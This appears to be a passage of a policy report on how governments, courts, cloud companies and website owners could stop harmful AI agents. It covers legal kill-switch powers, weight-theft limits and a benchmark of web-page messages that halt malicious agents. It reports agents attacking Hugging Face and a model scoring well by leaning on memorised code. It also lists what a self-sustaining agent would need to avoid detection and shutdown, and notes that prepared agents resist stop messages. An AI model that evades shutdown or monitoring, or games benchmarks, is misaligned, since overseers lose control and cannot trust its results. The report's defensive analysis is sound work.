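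Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the June order in court. When Congress rewrote the export-control statute in 2018, it exempted decisions under that law from the usual court review of agency action. If the order rested on that statute, Anthropic could still have argued that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but not that the decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence, which is the argument companies use against most federal agencies.

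Export controls are also badly suited to loss of control. They make more sense for keeping a model from a foreign government than for stopping one that is already misbehaving. An agent running on American servers for an American company can attack a bank without any foreign national using it. If Anthropic becomes able to sort its users by nationality, a future order like the June one would leave the model available to every American, including criminals.

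Officials can also influence a release without giving an order. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest that month, and that the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. A company may find such a request hard to refuse, but it has no formal decision to appeal.

### What the EU and other governments can stop

The EU's AI Act provides for stopping AI systems at two poorly connected levels. One concerns high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider to build in a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. A human overseer at the organisation using the system can press the button, but no public authority can.

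The organisation must also suspend using the system if it has reason to think it presents a risk. It depends heavily on the provider's instructions to do this. A national authority can order a dangerous system off the market or have it disabled, but it may give the operator up to 15 working days to act, which is far too long for an offensive agent.

The retailer's agent would probably not need a stop button under Article 14, because testing a web shop for security flaws is not one of the listed high-risk uses. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk rules, including Article 14, would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

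The other level concerns general-purpose models, which matter more for offensive agents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power under Article 93 to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be

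0.03 × $68 billion ≈ $2 billion

Penalties at the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would take 102 days to reach the same total. A fine set as a percentage of turnover is therefore a much better deterrent for the largest developers. The company can still challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

However, the power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it could not have applied to the unreleased prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's voluntary code of practice commits developers to withdraw models whose risks are unacceptable, but developers decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable.

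Few other governments have binding rules on stopping AI. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a system that is already running. South Korea's law comes closest to a government kill switch. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But no agency is in charge, so two ministries could send conflicting requests. And because a request can go to a provider, a user or another agency, each recipient could wait for another to act.

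Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. China's 2026 rules for human-like chatbots let regulators stop a service if its provider refuses to make corrections, a condition similar to the one California's panel proposed.

### Orders to cloud companies and data centres

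All these orders depend on someone who can carry them out, but no law in Perez's survey covers the chips, the power supply or the servers an agent runs on.

Perez would therefore let the agency that oversees an AI system give emergency orders to cloud companies, companies that host models, and services that connect agents with their tools. The agency could issue an order only when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. It would have to identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other customers, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still needed.

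This route would help most when a developer refuses to act, cannot act or is in another country. However, a cloud company may not know which of its servers the agent is using. The agency should therefore have to ask the developer for a list of running copies first, unless waiting for an answer would be too dangerous.

Companies also need to cooperate before an emergency. After a malicious program called Conficker began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. Nobody could compel the members to act or to stay. Perez proposes a binding interruption plan, drawn up before the agent goes into use, for every company whose help would be needed to stop it. The retailer's plan would list the people to call at the model developer and the cloud company and specify who acts first. A certifier could check the plan during a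 drill.

American environmental law offers a model for the shutdown order. If there is no time to sue, the federal regulator can issue an air-pollution order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the government go to court. The environmental model is much better against an offensive agent, but 60 days without its servers could ruin a small company, so a limit of about a week would be safer here too.

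### What a court can order

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He is trying to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. Such a case mainly concerns harm that has already happened, but a victory for the state would make careless testing more expensive for every developer.

A claimant can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get an early injunction in federal court, the claimant must show that they will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Likely harm would be hard to show if the company had already shut down the agent responsible, but easier if it planned to repeat the same test with the same weaknesses.

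Courts can do more than stop a particular activity. Perez describes a 2021 order by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, against Everalbum, which had trained a face-recognition model on customers' photographs without proper consent. The agency made the company delete the model as well as the data. A later court-approved order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid combined deletion with a five-year ban on facial recognition in its shops. A court could in principle impose similar terms on a developer whose model had repeatedly attacked outsiders.

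Checking that a company has deleted a model is hard, because copies are easy to make and further training can disguise them. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement. An honest statement can still be wrong, as OpenAI's surviving copy in July showed. A court should appoint an independent expert to search for copies.

Courts also review shutdowns that officials have ordered. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order to withdraw all of a company's models because one had misbehaved could fail for the same reason.

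However, a business that wins in court may still not recover. After a court blocked the drilling order, the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A kill-switch law should therefore prevent officials from reissuing a blocked order without new evidence.

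The main limitation of this route is that it is slow. Before a court can act, somebody has to notice the harm, identify a defendant and gather evidence, which Hugging Face could not have done during the attack. Courts are more useful for deciding whether an emergency stop should continue than for ordering one in the first hour.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

A company ordered to shut down a model could argue that the government had denied it due process, restricted speech or taken its property. The strength of each argument depends on which of these routes the government used.

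Due process normally requires notice and a chance to be heard before the government deprives someone of property, but the Supreme Court has allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal officials halt dangerous mining at once and hear the operator's objections afterwards. The officials had five days to answer a request for temporary relief, the same period as in the AI Kill Switch Act. A mining order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing, whereas the bill lets a shutdown continue indefinitely. The bill would probably survive a general due process challenge, although a long shutdown without a hearing might not.

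The June export order is more vulnerable because the government gave so little explanation. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case involved national security. Anthropic could have demanded something similar, though perhaps only after obeying the order. Any new law should require officials to hand over the unclassified evidence within a day or two of an emergency order.

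Customers would have a harder time claiming a right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the effect on them was indirect. A court would probably rule the same way against a hospital that lost access to a model. Legislators who want hospitals to have a say will have to write that right into the law.

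People use models to write, learn and publish, so a shutdown order can raise a free-speech objection. Courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but they have also let governments regulate what code does. The objection is therefore weak against an order to stop an agent from breaking into a bank, which concerns the agent's actions. It is stronger against an order to withdraw a whole model, because that would also take the model away from millions of people who use it lawfully.

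The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the video service, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that Congress was responding to a foreign government's access to data, not trying to suppress particular opinions. The ruling helps defenders of a kill switch, but Congress had named TikTok in the law and given its owner 270 days to sell. Courts should give closer scrutiny to a shutdown that one official orders within hours, especially if that official recently criticised the model's political answers.

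The property argument is the weakest objection to a temporary shutdown. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a developer under a shutdown order keeps its weights, servers and staff. In 1942 the US government closed gold mines so that miners would move to work more useful for the war, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

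A developer would have a better claim to compensation if the government destroyed its only copy of a model or banned a safe model permanently. Even if the Constitution didn't require payment, Congress could compensate companies for shutdowns that a court later found unjustified. That would make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from a central fund rather than the budget of the agency that gave the order would reduce that risk.

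## Stopping agents that no certified company controls

A shutdown order is useful only if its recipient can stop the agent. Suppose a criminal downloads GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, rents chips under a false name, and uses the model to run an agent that attacks the retailer's payment company. There is no certificate to revoke, and Z.ai cannot shut down this copy. Other people may still be able to stop the agent, but they seldom have the information they need when an attack begins.

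| Where the agent's model runs | Who can still stop it | What they need to know | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company | Which customer and servers are involved | Every other copy of the weights |
| Foreign commercial service | The foreign developer | Which account the agent uses | The harness, with another model |
| Stolen weights on private hardware | Whoever controls the building's power or network | Where the hardware is | Copies in other buildings |
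| Machines the agent has taken over | Each machine's owner or internet provider | Which machines are affected | Footholds nobody has found |

In the first case, the website that hosts the weights can delete them, but this only prevents new downloads. The cloud company, however, can close the criminal's account within minutes. It can identify the account by comparing its own records with the IP addresses the attack came from, which the payment company can provide.

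A foreign developer that runs its own service has the same switches as an American one and may be willing to use them. Z.ai at first limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But an American official can only ask such a company to suspend an account.

Model weights are easier to protect than to recover once stolen. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, so limiting outgoing data slows their theft. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, but it would take 200 days if a research site let out only 10 gigabytes a day. The limit would barely delay theft of the harness, which is a much smaller file. Once the weights are on private hardware, chip licences might eventually be able to stop them from running, but for now someone has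 to find the hardware.

An agent that has taken over other people's machines needs enough computing power to run its model. Most office computers can't run a large model, so they would probably run small programs that take instructions from a model elsewhere. Disconnecting those machines cuts them off from the model, but their owners must first discover the takeover.

### What a head start can achieve

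A threshold that restricts the best closed models delays criminals until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that this takes six to seven months in cybersecurity. It compared GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group's cyber index, with the scores the best closed models had reached earlier.

The gap depends on the test. In July, AISI put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on its narrow tasks and almost seven on its simulated company network. Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

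GLM-5.3 also did better on some skills than on others. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to show that either model is better, and Mythos Preview was only about four months older. Full attacks were harder. In Irregular's tests, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026), GLM-5.3 refused nothing but completed only 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs it examined relied partly on the model's memory of the original code. Scores on familiar software may therefore exaggerate what the model can do with unfamiliar software, although Irregular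 has seen closed models rely on memory too.

Defenders can find and fix many security flaws in a few months. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months.

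A fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. If they continue at the same rate, the share still unrepaired after t days is

0.5^(t/55)

Suppose defenders use a restricted model to find a flaw and need two months to find it and write the fix.

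| Time until open-weight models catch up | Time left to install the fix | Systems still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 46% |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 18% |
| 10 months | 8 months | 5% |

Installing updates faster can make up for a short head start. If organisations repaired half of their remaining unrepaired systems every 14 days instead of every 55, a four-month gap would also leave only about 5% unrepaired. Helping hospitals and small utilities install updates may therefore be worth more than a few extra months of restriction.

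The table assumes that attackers learn of a flaw only when their own models can find it, but publishing a fix can reveal the flaw much sooner. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to do the same for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, working from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. At the repair rate Verizon measured, about 94% of systems are still unrepaired if an exploit appears five days after a fix. The head start therefore helps most while defenders are working in private. Once the fix is public, software makers should deliver it to users as quickly as possible.

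### Is certification still worth having?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer confine powerful cyber abilities to harmless users. Uren attributes this view to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and agrees with it.

Good evidence supports part of this claim. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and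 $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. By August, researchers had found that attackers used open-source agents against Taiwan's government.

However, the newest abilities can still do harm even if criminals already have an older one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If anyone could have used those models without checks, attackers would have gained the newest abilities at the same time as defenders, and Mozilla would have had no head start.

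Besides checking customers' identities, certification requires companies to contain their agents and demonstrate that they can stop them. This requirement would have been just as useful in the summer of 2026, when well-known organisations' own tests led to attacks, even if every criminal had owned a comparable model. Developers' security matters too, because a thief who stole the newest weights would immediately eliminate the six-month gap.

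The claim is strongest against certificates that restrict access to abilities anyone can download, because these mainly delay honest defenders. Every few months, a regulator could compare each restricted tier with the best open-weight model and drop the identity checks for abilities that have become freely available. It should keep the requirements for containment and a tested interrupt. By Epoch AI's estimate, vetting for a particular ability would be useful for about six months, the term of one certificate.

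### Agents that could keep themselves running

The hardest agent to stop would be one that needed no company or operator. Security researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, a system must at least be able to run an operation comparable to one by ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million.

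Such an agent would need to be good at hacking, but it would also have to keep its operation going. It would have to

- set up and maintain the machines it runs on;
- coordinate many copies of itself;
- obtain computing power and money;
- avoid detection and shutdown;
- adapt its methods and improve its abilities.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated well and adapted quickly, but they depended on OpenAI's servers. Most of the activity stopped when their runs ended. A regulator should therefore test whether an agent can pay for and operate its own servers, as well as whether it can break into other people's.

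A simple extrapolation suggests that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It assumes, among other things, that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles about every eight months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI more recently estimated, a three-year wait would shrink to about 21 months. But neither figure measures an agent's ability to obtain money or hide, so the date is very uncertain.

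People who supply what an agent needs can also interfere with it. Large cloud companies now check little more than a customer's means of payment. They could demand stronger proof of identity from anyone renting many chips, and payment companies could require registration before an agent makes large transfers. A cloud company could also slow or suspend a suspected account. In an extreme case, it could cut the power by hand on site, which could work even if an agent skilled at hacking has sabotaged the software controls.

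Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) arrange the measures against such agents in four layers. Developers *delay* attackers by securing model weights and giving defenders access to models first. Software makers and their customers *defend* likely targets by finding and repairing flaws. Defenders can *detect* an agent by setting up decoy systems that attract it and record how it behaves. They *disrupt* it by cutting off its computing power, money or connections. Many of these measures are untested against capable agents, so it makes sense not to depend on any one layer.

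Mittelsteadt and colleagues would make detection the priority, since nobody can disrupt an agent they haven't found. They describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts because the attackers were using its service. If they had used an open-weight model, no such company would have been in a position to notice them.

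Even commercial providers may each see only part of an attack, so requests that would look dangerous together might look harmless to each company. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the attackers who compromised Mexican government agencies and water utilities combined Claude with OpenAI's models. The proposed remedy is a common format for security alerts and an exchange through which model developers, cloud companies and others could share them. The exchange would be most useful if it passed on information quickly enough for someone to act.

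### Stopping an agent through what it reads

A website owner has no access to an attacker's model but can control what the attacker's agent reads on the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether a message on a web page can make a malicious agent stop. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. It also has 250 legitimate tasks to check whether a message also stops harmless agents.

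The agents used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 or a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. Some worked only with text, and others also used images. Lee and colleagues put the message on the second page each agent visited. They counted a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it saw the message, and they left out agents that had already refused the task on their own.

The study compared four kinds of message for stopping AI agents. The first three were a direct command to stop, a notice citing computer-crime laws, and a string of text that software had optimised to trigger refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to treat its task as illegitimate.

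| Message | Malicious agents halted, average of 13 set-ups | Legitimate tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of agents in its best set-up, which used Grok-4.3 with images. It stopped 39% of the agents without safety training, but only 16% of agents whose operator had prepared them to resist such messages. A serious attacker is more likely to prepare its agents in this way.

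The harm to legitimate agents is a bigger obstacle for an ordinary website. Lee and colleagues divide the fall in legitimate tasks completed by the share of all malicious runs that the message stopped. For AutoGuard with GPT-5.2, this gives

(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 ≈ 1.13

so each percentage point of malicious runs stopped cost 1.13 points of legitimate work. The direct command cost 1.47 points. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only where misuse would do the most damage, such as payment or bulk-export pages. For the retailer, a payment page would be a poor choice, because customers' shopping agents need it. The administrators' login page would be better, since no customer's agent should be there.

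The success rates are also upper limits in one respect, because the test ensured that agents would encounter the message, while a real agent might never open the page. Each result comes from a single run. The benchmark covers only agents that browse the web, not agents that run commands on servers, as those in July did. It measures whether an agent stopped, not whether the message prevented harm.

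An attacker can also run many copies of an agent. If ten copies each had an independent 47.1% chance of stopping, the chance that all ten would stop would be 0.471¹⁰, or about 0.05%. A message on a page is easy to add and might slow an attack, but regulators should not accept it as a substitute for an interrupt that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

### Giving agents an identity

Harmful agents would be easier to stop without blocking legitimate ones if the legitimate ones could identify themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry a lasting identifier that the receiving system can verify cryptographically. A water company could then tell its maintenance contractor's agent from an unknown one. If an agent with an identifier misbehaved, the company could trace it to its operator, block that identifier and warn others.

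An identifier is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a criminal has no reason to register an agent honestly and might steal a legitimate identifier. It is more useful as a condition for entry. For example, a water company can keep unidentified software out of its control systems, whatever the software is for. An ordinary web shop would find this harder, since it wants business from customers whose agents have no identifier. Governments would have to agree on common standards early, or a contractor's agent might need a different identifier for every customer.

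The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in September 2026. The standards would cover how organisations can verify, monitor and continuously inventory agents, and revoke an agent's access at any moment, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

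Under the bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill relies mainly on federal agencies and their contractors to adopt them. Their adoption of the standards could still influence the wider market, because a software company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a less secure version for other customers.

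Despite its name, the bill would mostly help organisations stop agents on their own networks. The retailer could find an agent that an employee had installed without permission, but it would gain no power over a criminal's agent on rented servers. An inventory of only registered agents would miss an intruding agent, so the standards should require organisations to search for unknown agents. Several of the bill's backers, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security products and could profit from the standards. NIST should therefore ensure that free software can meet them.

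### What companies may block, and where national orders end

Private companies can already do a lot to stop these agents without a new law. The payment company may refuse any connection to its own systems. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, which normally forbid attacks on others. A website that hosts models can remove files under its own rules. Internet providers can discard traffic that threatens their networks. EU rules on open internet access generally forbid providers from blocking traffic, but allow it for only as long as necessary to protect the network's security.

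None of these companies may break into someone else's computer to delete an agent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general exception for victims who hack back, and such an exception would be dangerous when the attack comes through an innocent hospital's machines. Officials can ask a court for a warrant instead. In April 2021, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a warrant to remove malicious programs from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the attackers in. If an agent could return within minutes, officials and owners would need to fix the flaw as well.

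Network operators risk blocking too much. Many customers may share one address on a cloud service, so blocking it to stop an agent could also cut off a clinic. In an extreme emergency, the biggest network operators in many countries could in theory work together to take large parts of the internet offline. This would also cut off people trying to repair the damage, and programs already on infected machines would keep running.

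A national order binds only people and companies that the country can reach. The US government can order an American cloud company to suspend a foreign customer, but it can't make a Chinese data centre do so. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that put models, including powerful open-weight ones, on the European market. The European Commission could order Z.ai to withdraw such a model from that market, but copies already downloaded would still work. Blocking downloads in Europe would also deprive European defenders of a tool like the one Hugging Face used in July.

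The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, is the closest thing to an international emergency system. Its members must keep a contact point available at all hours and help one another preserve electronic evidence quickly. The United States and most European countries belong to it, but China and Russia do not. The treaty does not let any member order a shutdown in another country.

Police forces can act together when they have time to prepare. In Operation Endgame in May 2024, authorities in Europe and North America took down or disrupted more than 100 servers that criminals used to spread malicious software. Finding an agent is much harder than carrying out planned raids on known servers, because the agent may move before officials have translated the first request.

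The exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would help coordinate such work across borders, but it doesn't exist yet and would depend on its members' willingness to act. Political support for common rules is also weak. Axios reports that in early September, American officials urged the G20 group of large economies to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

Governments that want to cooperate could agree on a short emergency procedure without waiting for a general treaty on AI. Each would name an office that can contact its cloud companies at any hour, and specify what evidence that office needs. A request could include the IP addresses and times of the attack and a sample of the logs, and the receiving office would have to reply within an hour. The office could first have the cloud company briefly suspend the servers involved and keep a copy of their contents as evidence. A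 local court would decide whether the suspension should continue. China would have a reason to join, because an escaped agent could attack Chinese companies as easily as American ones.
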